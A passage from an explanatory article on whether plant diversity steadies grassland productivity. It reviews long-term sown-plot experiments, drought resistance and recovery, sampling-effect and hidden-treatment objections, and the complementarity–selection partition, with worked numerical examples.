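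The assumption that other species take over instantly is optimistic. *The Causes and Consequences of Compensatory Dynamics in Ecological Communities* (Gonzalez and Loreau, 2009) describes a 30-year study in which researchers removed three dominant species of kangaroo rat from experimental plots. None of the rodents already living there made up for the loss. About 20 years after the removal, a species of pocket mouse colonised the plots and eventually used 66% as much energy as the kangaroo rats had.

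### Steady totals from unsteady populations

The split between species also explains how diversity can make a total more stable while making each population less stable. Grassland experiments have measured this contrast. The table below uses the same values as the two-species example, except that b is 0.5 and there are up to eight species.

| Number of species | Excess in the total that disappears each year | Imbalance between species that disappears each year | CV of each species | CV of the total |
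|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| 4 | 50% | 10% | 21% | 6% |
| 8 | 50% | 6% | 29% | 4% |

Each added species gives the others one more competitor that can take their place, so each population returns to its usual level more slowly and fluctuates more widely. The combined total recovers at the same speed however many species there are, but it becomes steadier as species are added because their independent responses to the weather average out. If all the species responded identically, adding more would not change how steady the populations or the total were.

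These population swings can also affect how variance scales with the mean. De Mazancourt and colleagues name competition and chance births and deaths as known reasons why variance scales with the mean raised to a power between 1 and 2.

May's result concerns the third column of the table, because his test of stability requires every population to recover. Recovery takes longer as species are added, but it never fails here because each species limits itself more than it limits any other. May's randomly drawn interactions can prevent the populations from recovering at all. His conclusion and the steadier totals can therefore both be true of the same meadow.

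Both effects also appear in communities whose species differ. Ives and Carpenter (2007), in *Stability and Diversity of Ecosystems*, generated 10,000 random communities of competitors at each level of diversity. On average, the more diverse communities took longer to return to equilibrium after a disturbance because of competition, but their totals varied less because their species responded differently to the environment. They tried thirteen definitions of stability in all. Stability rose with diversity under four, fell under six and hardly changed under three.

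The explanation is incomplete. *Linking biodiversity and ecosystems* notes that in some experiments populations became more stable with more species, and suggests that the theory may still lack something important. The symmetrical model also assumes that fluctuations are small and that no species dies out. A population that swings widely is more likely to disappear, and if enough populations disappear, the total loses the variety that kept it steady.

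### Why the species are out of step

The formulas for statistical averaging take the correlation between species as given. The insurance hypothesis explains that correlation by what the species need and tolerate, such as how much water they require or which temperatures suit them. Unlike averaging alone, it therefore implies that ecologists should be able to predict how steady a mixture will be by measuring how each species responds to the weather when it grows by itself.

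De Mazancourt and colleagues tested this with four grassland experiments, in Minnesota, Texas, Germany and the Netherlands. They estimated each species' growth rate and its response to good and bad years from plots where it grew alone. They took only each species' average abundance from the mixtures. Their predictions explained between 22% and 75% of the differences in CV among the plots. In three of the experiments, the number of species sown predicted CV almost as well or somewhat worse. In Texas, the number of species explained only 13% of the differences, while their predictions explained 75%.

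The test only partly supported the insurance hypothesis. In all four experiments, plots with more species had less synchronous responses to the weather, as the hypothesis requires. But this lower synchrony detectably contributed to steadier totals only in Texas. Greater biomass contributed in all four experiments, which in the theory it does by reducing the effect of chance. The experiments had run for only 8 to 13 years, and de Mazancourt and colleagues suggest that this may have been too short to detect the effect of the weather reliably. Species have few chances to compensate for one another in a short run of fairly ordinary years.

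By the same theory, the protection should fail when an event affects all the species in the same way. Species with different water needs fluctuate out of step as long as wet and dry years stay within the range that some of them tolerate, but they decline together in a drought too severe for any of them. Their different water needs also give no protection against a herbicide that kills them all. If sixteen species have an average correlation of 0.1 in their responses to ordinary weather, synchrony is 0.16 and the variation due to weather is about 40% of what it would be for one species. If an extreme event raises the correlation to 0.8, synchrony rises to 0.81 and the variation rises to about 90% of the single-species level.

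Ecologists could not predict this from a long record of steady harvests, or from growing each species alone in the same years. To find out whether a meadow is insured against a worse drought, they have to expose its species to one, or know enough about their roots and leaves to predict which would survive.

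## Grassland experiments that set the number of species

Ecologists sow plots themselves and randomly assign the number of species in each, so that species richness doesn't vary along with soil and moisture. The longest-running experiment of this kind began in May 1994 in a seven-hectare field at Cedar Creek in Minnesota.

### Ten years at Cedar Creek

The experimenters marked out 168 plots, each 9 by 9 metres, and randomly assigned each one to hold 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species. Each level had between 29 and 39 plots. They drew the species for each plot at random from a pool of 18 perennials: four warm-season grasses, four cool-season grasses, four legumes (plants that can fix nitrogen from the air), four other herbs and two woody plants. Every plot got the same weight of seed, divided equally among its species.

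To maintain the plots, crews weeded them three or four times a year and burned the whole field each spring. Every August they clipped, dried and weighed the plants in a few narrow strips per plot, choosing new strips each year. Most of the sown species survived. In *Diversity and Productivity in a Long-Term Grassland Experiment*, Tilman, Reich and colleagues (2001) counted about 12 planted species in two square metres of a typical 16-species plot.

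Tilman, Reich and Knops (2006) report the main stability results in *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment*. They used the harvests from 1996 to 2005, when growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold. Plots with more species kept gaining biomass over those years, and an ordinary standard deviation would count that steady gain as variation. The researchers therefore fitted a trend to each plot and measured the scatter around it.

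On average, the 16-species plots were about 70% more stable than the monocultures. If a monoculture had a CV of 40%, a plot 70% more stable would have a CV of about 24%. Richer plots were also steadier within separate two-year and five-year periods, so the result did not depend on removing the trend. Individual species, however, were less steady in the richer plots.

To find out why the totals were steadier, Tilman and colleagues looked for a sign of each of three possible causes:

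- Statistical averaging requires a species' variance to scale as its mean raised to a power z that is greater than 1. They measured z at 1.60. The summed variances of the species were also lower in richer plots, after allowing for differences in total biomass.
- Overyielding requires the total to rise with the number of species. From 2001 to 2005, plots with 16 species had on average 180% more biomass than monocultures, or 2.8 times as much.
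- A "covariance effect" requires the summed covariances between species to become more negative as species are added. They found no such trend.

They concluded that averaging and overyielding had steadied the totals and that covariance had not. But these tests show only which causes could have contributed, not how much each one did.

The formula for independent, equally common species gives a rough estimate of how much averaging could increase stability. With z at 1.60, sixteen species should be 16^0.3, or 2.3, times as stable as one. Averaging alone would therefore make the richest plots 130% more stable, nearly twice the gain that Tilman and colleagues observed.

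Including the extra biomass widens the gap. Each of the 16 species would then average 2.8/16, or 17.5%, of the biomass of a monoculture, and have 0.175^1.6, or about 6%, of its variance. The 16 variances add up to almost exactly the variance of one monoculture. Total biomass would therefore have the same standard deviation as a monoculture's and a mean 2.8 times as high, so it should be 180% more stable, not 70%.

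Several things could explain the shortfall. The species were not equally common. If five of them made up four fifths of the biomass, for example, averaging alone would give a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.3. The species also experienced the same weather, and an average correlation of 0.12 between them would lower the predicted factor from 2.8 to 1.7. But such a correlation should have made the summed covariances rise with the number of species, and they showed no clear trend, so correlation is probably not the whole explanation. Finally, the biomass figure comes from the second half of the decade, when the mixtures were further ahead of monocultures. The 16-species plots produced about 70% more than monocultures in the experiment's third year and over 200% more by the thirteenth.

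Averaging alone could account for more than the observed gain, so the 2006 numbers do not show how much overyielding added. In their 2014 review, Tilman and colleagues attribute the steadier totals more to the extra biomass than to averaging. An analysis of four experiments by de Mazancourt and colleagues supports this view, since greater biomass was the only consistent contributor.

Plots with more root mass were also steadier, probably because perennial plants store nutrients and energy in their roots and can draw on them in a bad year. Plots with legumes were somewhat less steady. Plots with more species were still steadier after Tilman and colleagues accounted for root mass and legumes.

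### The same test at eight European sites

Cedar Creek is one field with poor, sandy soil. The BIODEPTH project ran similar experiments at eight European sites, including some in Sweden, Portugal and Greece. *General stabilizing effects of plant diversity on grassland productivity through population asynchrony* (Hector, Hautier and colleagues, 2010) analysed three years of harvests from 480 plots with between 1 and 32 species. Nearly every mixture grew in two identical plots, which helped separate the effect of species number from that of a particular combination of species.

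Each doubling of the number of species lowered the CV of the community total by about 5 percentage points and raised the CV of individual populations by about 11. The first figure is fairly uncertain (95% confidence interval 1 to 9 points), and the effect varied in size between sites. In Greece, plots with more species did not produce more or vary less relative to their mean.

Hector and colleagues also added up the biomass of the grasses, the legumes and the other herbs separately. On average, adding species had no clear effect on how steady each group's biomass was. Total biomass did become steadier, so differences between the three groups cannot fully explain the result. Species within a group must also have risen and fallen at different times.

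Hector and colleagues tested asynchrony directly using only the two-species plots, because the average correlation between species cannot be very negative in larger communities. Pairs with more negative correlations had steadier totals. The CV was about 11 points lower for each drop of 1 in the correlation, such as from +0.5 to −0.5. Overyielding had no detectable effect on steadiness in these plots, although across all the mixtures, those that overyielded more were steadier.

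This is weaker support for the insurance hypothesis than it seems. If two species' own variances stay the same, a lower correlation between them necessarily lowers the variance of their sum. Three years are also too few to estimate a correlation well. Even if two species fluctuated independently, with normally distributed variation, three years of data would show a correlation beyond +0.9 or −0.9 more than a quarter of the time. Hector and colleagues could not tell how much of the asynchrony came from different responses to the weather and how much from competition. Their result does show that pairs of grassland plants differ enough in synchrony to matter for the harvest.

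### What changes as the plots get older

Most biodiversity experiments have lasted one to three years. Ecologists set up an experiment on former arable land at Jena, Germany, in 2002, and it has run long enough to show whether the effect lasts. Its plots hold 1 to 16 species from a pool of 60 grassland plants, and a few plots hold all 60. Crews weed the plots two or three times a year, mow them twice and take away the hay.

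Wagg, Roscher and colleagues (2022), in *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment*, analysed 17 years of harvests in overlapping five-year periods. The stabilising effect of species richness grew for roughly the first decade and then levelled off. The effect of richness on average yield grew over time, while its effect on the standard deviation fluctuated without a trend. The stability advantage therefore grew mainly because richer plots lost less of their yield.

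At Cedar Creek, the gap in yield between mixtures and monocultures widened because the mixtures became more productive, while the monocultures showed no trend. At Jena, plots at every level of richness became less productive, with monocultures declining fastest and 16-species plots slowest. Wagg and colleagues suggest that diseases and pests specific to one plant build up where it grows alone, and that repeated mowing removes nutrients which legumes and soil microbes can partly replace in a mixture. *Diversity-dependent temporal divergence of ecosystem functioning in experimental ecosystems* (2017) compared 26 long-running grassland and forest experiments and found that the effect of diversity grew mainly because functioning improved more in the richer communities and, in grasslands, also because it declined in the poorer ones.

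A mixture that builds up soil fertility provides something a farmer would otherwise have to buy. But if the mixture's advantage comes from monocultures deteriorating, resowing or fertilising them may remove much of that advantage.

During the first decade at Jena, individual species were less steady in plots with more species, but this effect had largely disappeared by the end of the second decade. By then, greater yields in the richer plots had offset the larger swings of their species. This change may explain why experiments and observational studies disagree about the steadiness of single species. Wagg and colleagues think that sown communities may be becoming more like natural ones as they age, although it would take more years to see whether the effect of species number on steadiness turns positive.

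All these results concern plant growth above ground. *Diversity Promotes Temporal Stability across Levels of Ecosystem Organization in Experimental Grasslands* (Proulx, Wirth and colleagues, 2010), an earlier analysis of the Jena experiment, examined 42 measurements of twelve ecological functions. In plots with more plant species, the numbers of parasitic wasps and other above-ground insects were steadier, and so was resistance to weeds. Earthworms, other soil animals, soil moisture and soil nutrients showed no significant gain in steadiness. Some of these measurements covered only one or two years, so the lack of a significant gain may just reflect too little data. Still, steadier plant growth is not good evidence that the rest of the ecosystem is steadier too.

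### How much of the extra yield depends on species taking turns

If different species do best in different years, a mixture can yield more on average as well as vary less. *Quantifying effects of biodiversity on ecosystem functioning across times and places*, by Isbell and colleagues, gives a way to measure this gain. It starts from the net biodiversity effect, which is the yield of a mixture minus the average yield of its species grown alone. The table, based on the paper's examples, shows three ways two species, A and B, can produce the same net effect. Yields are in grams per square metre.

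| | A alone, years 1 and 2 | B alone, years 1 and 2 | Mixture, years 1 and 2 | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One species is always better | 100, 100 | 50, 50 | 100 (all A), 100 (all A) | Selection |
| The better species changes | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 100 (all A), 100 (all B) | Temporal insurance |
| The species share resources | 75, 75 | 75, 75 | 100 (half each), 100 (half each) | Complementarity |

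In every case, the species average 75 grams alone and the mixture produces 100, a gain of 25. In the first case, a farmer could get the same yield by sowing only A. In the second, the yield depends on both species because each does well in a different year. In the third, it depends on both every year, perhaps because their roots draw on different depths of soil. Isbell and colleagues identify the second kind of gain by measuring whether each species takes a larger share of the mixture in the years when it grows best alone, and they make the same comparison across places.

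These insurance effects made up 19% of the net biodiversity effect in their 18-year grassland experiment, so about four fifths of the extra yield did not depend on species taking turns. The 19% is a share of the gain in average yield and does not measure how much insurance steadied the mixture's harvest. In the table, the species that change places would each have an erratic harvest alone, but the mixture's harvest is perfectly steady.

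### Added nitrogen, added carbon dioxide and fewer insects

Most grassland outside experiments gets extra nitrogen from fertiliser or polluted air, and all of it now grows in air with more carbon dioxide than in the past. BioCON, a second experiment at Cedar Creek, varies nitrogen, carbon dioxide and the number of species. It has 296 plots of 2 by 2 metres with 1, 4, 9 or 16 species. Pipes raise the carbon dioxide concentration by 180 parts per million in half of the plots, and half of the plots at each carbon dioxide level receive added nitrogen every year.

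Huang, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Nitrogen and CO2 enrichment interact to decrease biodiversity impact on complementarity*, analysed 24 years of BioCON harvests. Extra nitrogen raised yields more in species-poor plots, which narrowed the yield advantage of species-rich plots. The researchers suspect that the extra nitrogen made legumes less common in the mixtures, so other plants benefited less from the nitrogen that legumes fix. But neither extra nitrogen nor extra carbon dioxide, alone or together, detectably changed how much steadier the species-rich plots were.

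Zhao and colleagues had found that BioCON's richer plots were no steadier, whereas Huang and colleagues found that they were clearly steadier overall, even though individual species were less steady. The result therefore seems to depend on how ecologists analyse the data, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on BioCON alone.

Since 2008, researchers have sprayed small areas inside 33 of the original 1994 plots with insecticide, leaf fungicide, soil fungicide, or all three. In *Consumers Modulate Effects of Plant Diversity on Community Stability*, Liang, Cappelli and colleagues (2025) compared 15 years of harvests from the sprayed and unsprayed areas. More plant species raised both the mean harvest and its standard deviation, but the mean rose nearly twice as much. Harvests in plots with more species therefore varied more in grams but less relative to the mean.

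Spraying with all three pesticides raised the mean by about 24% and the standard deviation by about 32%, but made no detectable difference to the stability of the total. It made the plant species less asynchronous, especially in the 16-species plots, where asynchrony was about 19% higher in the unsprayed areas. This difference appeared in the full 15 years of data but not in the first five or ten. Liang and colleagues conclude that losing insects and fungi can destabilise plant communities. Their data support a weaker claim, that such losses reduce asynchrony, which is one of the things that keep a community steady. They did not count the insects or fungi directly, and a fence kept out deer and other mammals, which can affect plants more than insects do.

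### From weeded plots to ordinary land

Experimenters assign the number of species to each plot at random, so differences in soil or moisture are unlikely to explain why plots with more species are steadier. However, a plot with more species is also more likely to include a very productive one (the sampling effect). Similar results from Minnesota and several European countries are strong evidence that adding species can steady a grassland's total growth.

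These experiments are a much poorer guide to the size of the effect on ordinary land, mainly because the plots were weeded. Without weeding, other species move into a plot sown with only one. When Tilman and colleagues stopped weeding small areas of the Cedar Creek plots, both the number of species and the total biomass increased more where few species had been sown. Hector and colleagues report that longer records from some BIODEPTH sites agree with their three-year results as long as the weeding continues. The experiments therefore measure what happens when species are missing and others are prevented from replacing them. These conditions resemble a sprayed field of a single crop, but not most pastures.

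Comparing 16 species with one also exaggerates the effect of a typical species loss. A pasture is more likely to go from 16 species to 12. The average BIODEPTH slope implies that this would raise the CV of its total by about 2 percentage points, compared with about 21 for going from 16 to 1. A manager could easily miss a 2-point change among the ordinary differences between years.

Other evidence makes the experiments look more realistic. At five BIODEPTH sites, all species in the most diverse plots started with equal shares, but within three years a few species dominated those plots as strongly as a few dominated nearby natural grassland. The Jena results also suggest that short experiments underestimate the effect in old communities.

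Statistical averaging seems to matter in unsown grassland too. *Climate variability reduces biomass stability in species-rich grasslands, depending on management* (2026) examined species-rich meadows and pastures. Averaging generally contributed the most to the stability of their total growth, more than steady dominant species or asynchrony beyond what averaging produces. Land use also mattered. Total growth varied more in the meadows than in the pastures, largely because summer droughts reduced it more in the meadows.

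## Drought and other climate extremes: resistance and recovery

A meadow can be steady over ten years because it loses little in a drought (resistance) or because it regrows quickly afterwards (recovery, or resilience). The CV combines the two and also includes ordinary years, so a rancher can't tell from the ten-year results at Cedar Creek how a species-rich pasture would do in the worst summer.

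### Grams lost and shares lost

Resistance alone can mean two things. The numbers below are invented and are in grams per square metre.

| | Species-poor plot | Species-rich plot |
|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 200 | 500 |
| Drought year | 120 | 350 |
| Loss in grams | 80 | 150 |
| Loss as a share of normal growth | 40% | 30% |
| Year after the drought | 160 | 425 |
| Growth that year as a share of normal | 80% | 85% |
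| Share of the loss regained | 50% | 50% |

The species-rich plot is less resistant by the absolute measure, because it loses nearly twice as many grams, but more resistant by the proportional measure. Griffin and colleagues prefer the proportional measure, which is consistent with the CV because both are relative to normal output. It is also more useful to a rancher who keeps as many cattle as the pasture normally feeds. In the drought, that rancher would have to find fodder for 40% of the herd on the first plot and 30% on the second. Despite its larger loss, the species-rich plot still grows almost three times as much as the other during the drought.

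Recovery is harder to measure than resistance. Suppose a species-rich plot loses less in a drought than a species-poor one, and both regain half of their loss within a year. They have recovered equally fast, but the species-rich plot is closer to normal because it lost less. Griffin and colleagues report that most studies of recovery had not removed this effect of resistance. To remove it, researchers have to kill the same share of every species and then watch the community regrow. Steiner and colleagues did this in 2006 with small aquatic communities, and the more diverse ones recovered better when nutrients were scarce, but not when they were plentiful.

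### Cedar Creek in the drought of 1987–88

Tilman and Downing (1994), in *Biodiversity and stability in grasslands*, studied the effects of Minnesota's most severe drought in 50 years. It struck in the middle of an 11-year study of more than 200 grassland plots at Cedar Creek, so they had harvests from before and during the drought. They measured resistance as the proportional rate at which a plot's biomass declined. A plot whose biomass halves over two years declines at a continuous rate of about 35% a year, whether it started at 200 grams or 500.

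Plots that had held more species before the drought lost a smaller share of their biomass. Resistance rose steeply over the first few species and then levelled off. Tilman and Downing took this as support for the idea that a richer community is more likely to contain species that can withstand a drought. A rival idea was that many species are so similar that extra ones make no difference once the main types of plant are present. The levelling off gives some support to that idea too, since a plot with 20 species could apparently lose several with little effect on its resistance.

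However, these plots differed in richness largely because researchers had given them different amounts of nitrogen fertiliser, and nobody had set them up to test diversity. Later in 1994, Thomas Givnish objected that the fertiliser had also changed which species were present. Fertiliser tends to favour fast-growing plants, which according to Griffin and colleagues tend to be more vulnerable to stress. The fertilised plots might therefore have done badly in the drought regardless of how many species they held. Huston (1997), in *Hidden treatments in ecological experiments*, made this objection part of a wider attack on the field's experiments.

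Tilman, Downing and Wedin replied to Givnish in *Does diversity beget stability?* (1994). The best evidence for their side is that species-rich plots were still clearly more resistant after Tilman and Downing adjusted statistically for added nitrogen, species composition and many other differences, as Tilman and colleagues recount in their 2014 review. The effect on resistance held when Tilman reanalysed the data in 1996. Tilman and Downing had also reported in 1994 that species-rich plots recovered more fully, but Griffin and colleagues note that this effect disappeared in the reanalysis.

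Adjustments like these work best when some fertilised plots are rich in species and some unfertilised plots are poor in them. If fertiliser and low richness nearly always occur together, few plots can be used to separate their effects. The drought is good evidence that something about the species-poor plots made them vulnerable, but weaker evidence that it was the number of species. Frank and McNaughton reported in 1991 that more diverse plant communities in Yellowstone were steadier through the 1988 drought, but they also compared communities whose diversity had not been set experimentally.

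### A drought imposed on purpose

Pfisterer and Schmid avoided the fertiliser problem in *Diversity-dependent production can decrease the stability of ecosystem functioning* (2002). They imposed an eight-week drought on the sown plots at the Swiss BIODEPTH site. Plots with more species lost more biomass, but the loss as a share of growth before the drought did not depend on the number of species. Nine months later, the species-rich plots had also recovered less well.

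Pfisterer and Schmid suggested that the drought had disrupted the complementarity between species that lets a mixture outgrow its species grown alone. If so, species-rich plots could lose this extra growth, which monocultures never had.

Tilman and colleagues responded in their 2006 paper on the ten-year results. They pointed out that diversity neither raised nor lowered resistance on the proportional measure, which corresponds to their own measure of stability. They added that the species-rich Swiss plots had been steadier than the others over the four years before the drought. Diversity might therefore have varying effects in the short term and still make growth steadier in the long term.

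This is a good answer to the claim that diversity reduced resistance, but the insurance hypothesis still has a problem. If species differ in drought tolerance, richer plots should have lost a smaller share, and they did not. Four steady years before the drought are of little use as insurance against the drought itself. Tilman and colleagues also did not discuss the slower recovery.

Other tests were no clearer. Griffin and colleagues counted 17 from this period. Five found that diversity increased resistance, eight found no effect and four found that it reduced resistance. Only three of the five positive results concerned drought; the other two involved heated soil and exposure to invading plants.

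Griffin and colleagues offer the explanation that a mixture that grows more than a monoculture also needs more water, so the same eight weeks without rain are harder on each plant. This extra demand can outweigh the benefit of a wider range of tolerances among the species. In an experiment by Van Peer and colleagues, species-rich plots lost a larger share of their growth in a hot drought because they needed more water than their roots could take up.

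If this is right, diversity should protect best where more diverse communities do not start with more biomass. Three studies fit this prediction, including one on mosses and their relatives and one in German grassland that found greater resistance below ground but not above it. Griffin and colleagues call this support tentative because there were too few studies for a proper test.

### Pooling 46 experiments

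*Biodiversity Increases the Resistance of Ecosystem Productivity to Climate Extremes* (Isbell, Craven and colleagues, 2015) pooled 46 experiments that manipulated grassland plant diversity. During climate events, productivity changed by about 50% in plots with one or two species and by about 25% in plots with 16 to 32 species. Diversity increased resistance whether the events were wet or dry, moderate or extreme, short or long.

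This is much stronger evidence than the Cedar Creek drought, because the experimenters set the number of species in each plot. It is also more reliable than any one of the earlier tests, several of which had few plots or covered a single event. Individual studies still disagree. *Species richness effects on grassland recovery from drought* lists four that found greater resistance in richer communities, seven that found no effect and three that found less resistance. Two studies appear twice because their results depended on what the researchers measured.

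The pooled figures also help explain why people disagreed over whether to measure drought losses in grams or as a proportion of normal growth. In their 2014 review, Tilman and colleagues estimated that highly diverse mixtures are roughly twice as productive as monocultures. Suppose a species-poor plot normally grows 100 grams and a species-rich one 200. A drought that cuts growth by half in the first and by a quarter in the second removes 50 grams from each. The species-rich plot is twice as resistant by the proportional measure but no more resistant by the absolute one. It still grows 150 grams during the drought, compared with 50 in the species-poor plot.

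In wet events, the change in growth is often a gain. A species-poor plot that grows 50% more in a rainy year counts as less resistant than a species-rich plot that grows 25% more, even though the extra hay may be useful to a farmer. Wright and colleagues reported in 2015 that flooding made diverse plant communities more productive and, for that reason, less stable. Resistance to wet years is therefore evidence that diversity makes growth more predictable, but little evidence that it protects against harm.

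Isbell and colleagues found no detectable effect of diversity on recovery. A year after a climate event, both species-poor and species-rich plots had often returned to normal or overshot it. This surprised the team, according to Mongabay's *greater biodiversity makes ecosystems more resistant to climate change* (2015), but it fits Loreau and de Mazancourt's simplest model, in which the total across species recovers at the same speed however many species there are.

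A yearly harvest is a coarse measure of recovery, though. If nearly every plot is back to normal by the next August, researchers cannot tell from the harvest which plots took two months and which took ten. Van Ruijven and Berendse reported in 2010 that diversity improved the recovery of grassland after a drought but not its resistance, the reverse of the pooled result. Of the seven tests of recovery that Griffin and colleagues list, four showed a positive effect of diversity, one showed a negative effect and two showed none. The positive results came from seaweeds, conifers, soil organisms and aquatic microcosms, so they are weak evidence about meadows.

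### Drier places and longer dry spells

Most drought experiments have depended on the weather, even when researchers also altered the rainfall. In the Utrecht University Biodiversity and Climate Variability Experiment, researchers control the drought by setting the water supply independently of the rain, using outdoor containers planted with 1 to 12 grassland species. *Biodiversity stabilizes productivity via trait–mediated drought resistance* reports that communities with more species were steadier over time, and attributes this to their resistance to drought. This supports the main conclusion of Isbell and colleagues in an experiment that controlled both the species and the drought.

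Much of the recent work is about where diversity helps most. *Biodiversity effects under climate extremes intensify with aridity in grasslands* combined data from many sites and compared them by the dryness of their climate and their longest run of days without rain. Diversity raised productivity most in arid grasslands during extreme drought. In less arid grasslands, longer dry spells weakened complementarity and strengthened selection effects, so a mixture's advantage depended more on a few species that did well. The statistical support for a link between aridity and complementarity is modest, since the confidence interval only just excludes zero. There was no clear link in forests.

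*Long-term aridity shapes grassland drought resistance* (Bertuol-Garcia, van den Brink and colleagues, 2026) draws on the International Drought Experiment, which simulates extreme drought at many sites with the same method. Strips of transparent panels over the plots intercept a fixed proportion of the rain (*Integrating multiple hypotheses to understand grassland drought resistance*, Journal of Ecology Blog, 2026). Bertuol-Garcia and colleagues found that a site's long-term aridity influences how well its plants resist drought, and how much plant diversity and plant type affect that resistance. They recommend extra support for very arid sites, which they consider vulnerable. A single figure for the benefit of diversity, such as the halving in the pooled experiments, will therefore be wrong for many grasslands.

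In theory, protection should weaken once a drought is severe enough to harm every species similarly. Isbell and colleagues still found greater resistance in extreme events, but these were extreme relative to the other events that occurred during the experiments. The loss of complementarity in wetter grasslands could be an early sign of such weakening. So could a finding by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that long and intense dry periods can reduce the role of dominant grasses in keeping growth steady (Institute of Applied Ecology, *Extreme Drought Disrupts Grassland Stability, Weakening Dominant Grasses' Influence*, 2025). A pasture that relies on one robust grass may therefore lose that support when it is most needed. Ajowele and Darst (2026) still describe the relative importance of richness, evenness and dominance as debated.

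When droughts repeat, a plot may not have recovered from one before the next arrives. Earlier exposure to drought can help mixtures by strengthening complementarity in later droughts. But plots that resist drought better may recover from it less well. *Biodiversity promotes resistance but dominant species shape recovery of grasslands* followed 150 permanent plots in Germany for 11 years. Species-rich plots withstood extreme droughts better, but species-poor plots and those dominated by fast-growing plants recovered better. The species-rich plots were also farmed less intensively, which may account for part of the difference. A similar trade-off appears in *Climate variability reduces biomass stability in species-rich grasslands, depending on management*, where the meadows usually lost more than the pastures in dry summers but recovered better by the following spring in two of three comparisons.

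Such a trade-off could change which plot is preferable. Suppose both plots normally grow 100 grams. Plot A loses 25% in a drought and regains half of its shortfall by the next year, while plot B loses 50% and regains everything. After a single drought, plot A produces more over the two years, 162.5 grams compared with 150. If a drought comes every second year, plot A never fully recovers and eventually alternates between 60 and 80 grams, an average of 70, while plot B alternates between 50 and 100, an average of 75. Plot A still produces more in drought years, which matters most to a rancher who cannot store hay.

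## Objections to the design of biodiversity experiments

The best evidence that diversity stabilizes grassland, both during droughts and over decades, comes from plots that researchers planted with randomly chosen species. In 1997 the ecologists Lonnie Aarssen and Michael Huston separately pointed out that, with random selection, a plot that receives more species is more likely to contain whichever species grows best.

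### The chance of drawing the best species

Suppose a pool holds 18 species, as at Cedar Creek, and one of them far outgrows the rest. A plot sown with one species chosen at random has a 6% chance (1/18) of containing it, a plot with four has a 22% chance, and a plot with sixteen has an 89% chance. Suppose also that this species yields 400 grams per square metre, that each of the others yields 200, and that it takes over any plot it is in. The average yield then rises by 79%, from 211 grams with one species to 244 with four and 378 with sixteen, although no species has helped another.

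A plot with more species is more likely to include the one that grows best, which ecologists call the sampling effect. If species disappear at random, this effect makes their loss harmful, because any species lost might be the best one. But a farmer who already knows which grass grows best can sow it alone.

The sampling effect can also occur outside experiments. Aarssen, Laird and Pither argued in *Is the productivity of vegetation plots higher or lower* (2003) that it should be strong on recently disturbed ground. Most plant species are small and a few are very large, so where chance decides which ones arrive, only patches with many species are likely to include a large one. Later the large species crowd out the small ones, and the most productive patches end up with few species. They also predicted that where the sampling effect occurs, one or a few species should make up most of the biomass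 in the productive, species-rich plots.

Hector, Loreau and Schmid, in *Biodiversity manipulation experiments*, compared BIODEPTH plots dominated by one species (more than 70% of the biomass) with the rest. Each doubling of the number of species added about 68 grams per square metre in the dominated plots and 108 grams in the others. If the gain had come mainly from one productive species taking over, it should have been larger in the dominated plots. The comparison is imperfect, though, because drought and frost had killed many plants at the unproductive Swedish and Portuguese sites, which may have left those plots both dominated and low-yielding.

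### Treatments nobody intended

Huston saw the sampling effect as one example of a wider problem. An experimenter who changes several things at once but names only one as the treatment may credit it with effects the others caused. Huston called these other changes "hidden treatments". One kind arises when researchers create differences in richness by changing something else, such as fertiliser in the 1994 drought study, and another when they choose species non-randomly, for instance if only the richest plots contain any tall plants. Huston re-examined three types of experiment and concluded that hidden treatments had caused the reported gains in productivity, nutrient use and stability.

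Researchers can avoid fertiliser differences by sowing the plots themselves and avoid bias in the choice of species by selecting them at random, but equalising seed across plots is harder. Guo (2011), in *Seed size- and density-related hidden treatments in common biodiversity experiments*, reanalysed four experiments and found that the more diverse plots had usually received more seeds, which contributed to their productivity "to some degree".

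Keeping the total weight of seed constant, as at Cedar Creek, doesn't fully solve this. Suppose one species has seeds of 1 milligram and another has seeds of 10. Ten grams of seed contain 10,000 seeds of the first species or 1,000 of the second, and an equal mixture by weight contains 5,500, the average of the two. If 5,000 seeds are enough to fill a plot, the monoculture with 1,000 seeds lowers the average growth of species-poor plots, and the extra seeds in the other monoculture do nothing to raise it.

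Seed density probably matters most in the first year or two. Perennials spread to fill gaps, so an advantage that came from seed density should shrink as plots age. But at Cedar Creek, the advantage of plots with more species grew for a decade.

Critics also asked whether the number of species sown was the right measure of diversity, since some species soon disappeared and others became rare. Hector, Loreau and Schmid repeated the BIODEPTH analysis with the number of species still present, and with two indices that also include evenness. Average biomass rose with diversity on every measure. But the particular combination of species accounted for 39% of the variation in biomass, more than any other factor in the analysis, so two plots with eight species each can differ a great deal in yield.

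### Splitting the extra yield in two

In 2001 Michel Loreau and Andy Hector published a method that became the standard reply to the sampling objection. It measures how much of a mixture's extra yield comes from productive species displacing the rest. To use it, researchers need the yield of each species both in the mixture and grown alone.

Suppose plants grow equally well whatever species their neighbours belong to. In a mixture of N species sown in equal amounts, each species should then yield 1/N of what it yields alone. Let Mᵢ be the yield of species i in monoculture. Its relative yield is its yield in the mixture divided by Mᵢ, and ΔRYᵢ is that relative yield minus 1/N. Then

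gain = N × mean(ΔRY) × mean(M) + N × cov(ΔRY, M),

where the gain is the mixture's total yield minus the average of the monocultures. The first term is the complementarity effect, which is positive when species on average do better than their expected share. The second is the selection effect, which is positive when the species that yield most alone also gain most in the mixture.

Take two species, A and B, which yield 400 and 200 grams alone and 250 and 150 grams in a mixture.

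1. The monocultures average 300 grams and the mixture yields 400, so the gain is 100.
2. The relative yields are 250/400 = 0.625 and 150/200 = 0.75. Each should have been 0.5, so the values of ΔRY are 0.125 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.1875.
3. The complementarity effect is 2 × 0.1875 × 300 = 112.5.
4. A's monoculture yield is 100 above average and its ΔRY is 0.0625 below average. B has the opposite deviations. The covariance is therefore −6.25, and the selection effect is 2 × −6.25 = −12.5.

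The selection effect is negative here because B, the less productive species, gained more in relative terms. The table compares this mixture with two others that have the same monoculture yields, with all values in grams.

| What happens in the mixture | A | B | Total | Gain | Complementarity | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both do better than expected, B more so | 250 | 150 | 400 | 100 | 112.5 | −12.5 |
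| A replaces B | 400 | 0 | 400 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both do equally well | 300 | 150 | 450 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
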